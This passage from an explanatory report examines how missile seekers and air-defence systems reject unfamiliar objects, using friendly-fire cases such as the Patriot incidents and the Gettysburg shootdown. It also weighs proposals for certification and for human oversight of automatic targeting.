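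Later cases add little evidence about match criteria. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s and hit one. The Navy's inquiry called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to the military news site Task & Purpose. The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* lists a lack of joint training among the causes. Both findings suggest that supervision was at fault, but neither account establishes what the ship's software had shown.

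In March 2026 three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the loss to Kuwaiti air defences, but AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* reports that a Kuwaiti fighter may have shot them down. If so, the incident is not evidence about automatic classification in ground-based systems.

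### What is public about rejection in weapons

Brimstone has been in service for two decades, but the public sources on it contain no false acceptance rate, no rejection threshold and no test of whether its confidence matches its accuracy. MBDA's data sheet advertises "proven high confidence in mission success", which refers to the weapon's reliability and gives no probability to check. The inquiries into Patriot explain individual errors, but their public versions give no error rates for the classification rules.

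The public record on learned recognition is thinner. The closest example to a missile is still Westlake's thesis on simulated ship images, which has no technical chapter on rejection. Neither the maker nor the Ministry of Defence has to publish its test results, and the Army's inquiries into Patriot remain secret, so someone may have measured performance without releasing the figures. Without them, outsiders cannot check a claim that a seeker reliably ignores objects outside its training classes.

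*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy report from the Washington advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes requiring certification before the military awards a contract. The armed forces and Congress would then share evidence of where a system works and where it is most likely to fail. The group argues that brittleness, the tendency to fail in unusual situations, results from a system's design rather than its operators, and that the conditions for oversight are largely set once a system is fielded.

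The Patriot case supports much of this, since programmers had set the broad criteria long before the crew had one minute to decide. But Brimstone gained a human-aimed laser more than three years after entering service, so oversight can improve later when a user demands and pays for it. In the F/A-18 case, the fatal order was a human mistake that the automatic mode made easy, which also shows that operator error is hard to separate from design.

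### Whether rejection is enough

No official body or researcher in this record argues that rejecting poor matches is a sufficient safeguard by itself. Britton and colleagues come closest. They expected rules of engagement to shift from hitting any valid target to hitting the one that a commander had nominated, and proposed a method for this:

1. A surveillance radar maps the objects around the target, with their positions, sizes and measurement errors.
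2. The missile receives the map before launch or in flight.
3. On arrival, its seeker makes a map of its own.
4. Software compares the two and calculates the probability that each object the seeker sees is the nominated one.

That probability would then serve as a confidence measure in the decision to attack. They believed the method could allow attacks from a distance in cases that then needed an operator close by. It uses more evidence than a match to a single vehicle, so a lorry is less likely to be mistaken for the target if it stands in the wrong place among its neighbours.

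However, the method assumes that the nominated target appears in both maps. If the target has driven away, the software may have to choose among the remaining objects, much as a closed-set classifier does. Britton and colleagues mention ways to handle a missing target but prefer to avoid them because of the added complexity. They illustrate the method with one example and do not test whether its stated probabilities match how often it is right.

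According to SIPRI's survey, a seeker can apply the legal duty to distinguish military from civilian objects only crudely, by ignoring whatever does not fit its target description. It cannot tell whether the crew of a correctly identified tank has surrendered, or whether civilians are standing next to it. Someone else would have to judge this even if the seeker matched targets better and rejected every unknown object. The survey added that if deep learning became able to separate military from civilian objects, this could be decisive in the legal reviews that states must carry out on new weapons.

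Kayser and Pletsch (2023) argue in *Increasing complexity*, a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, that users must make up for the sensor's limits. They say users must understand what could trigger an attack, know the surroundings, and be able to limit the weapon's targets, area and duration. They quote the International Committee of the Red Cross, which wants users to be "reasonably certain" at launch that an attack will comply with the law of war. Under that standard, an unexplained acceptance rule is a problem even if it seldom errs, because the user cannot predict which unfamiliar objects it will accept.

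They also argue that older air defence guns such as Phalanx raised fewer concerns because they had fixed positions, nearby operators and simple target descriptions. The Patriot case suggests that these conditions are not enough. Its crew sat close to the launchers and its rules were simpler than a neural network's, but the crew did not know that an aircraft could satisfy the rules for a missile. Alabaster and Lewis propose a more direct test for trusting a machine with such a decision, which is whether people are confident that it is more reliable than a human operator. Applying this test requires measuring the error rates of both on the objects they would meet, including objects that neither was trained to recognise.
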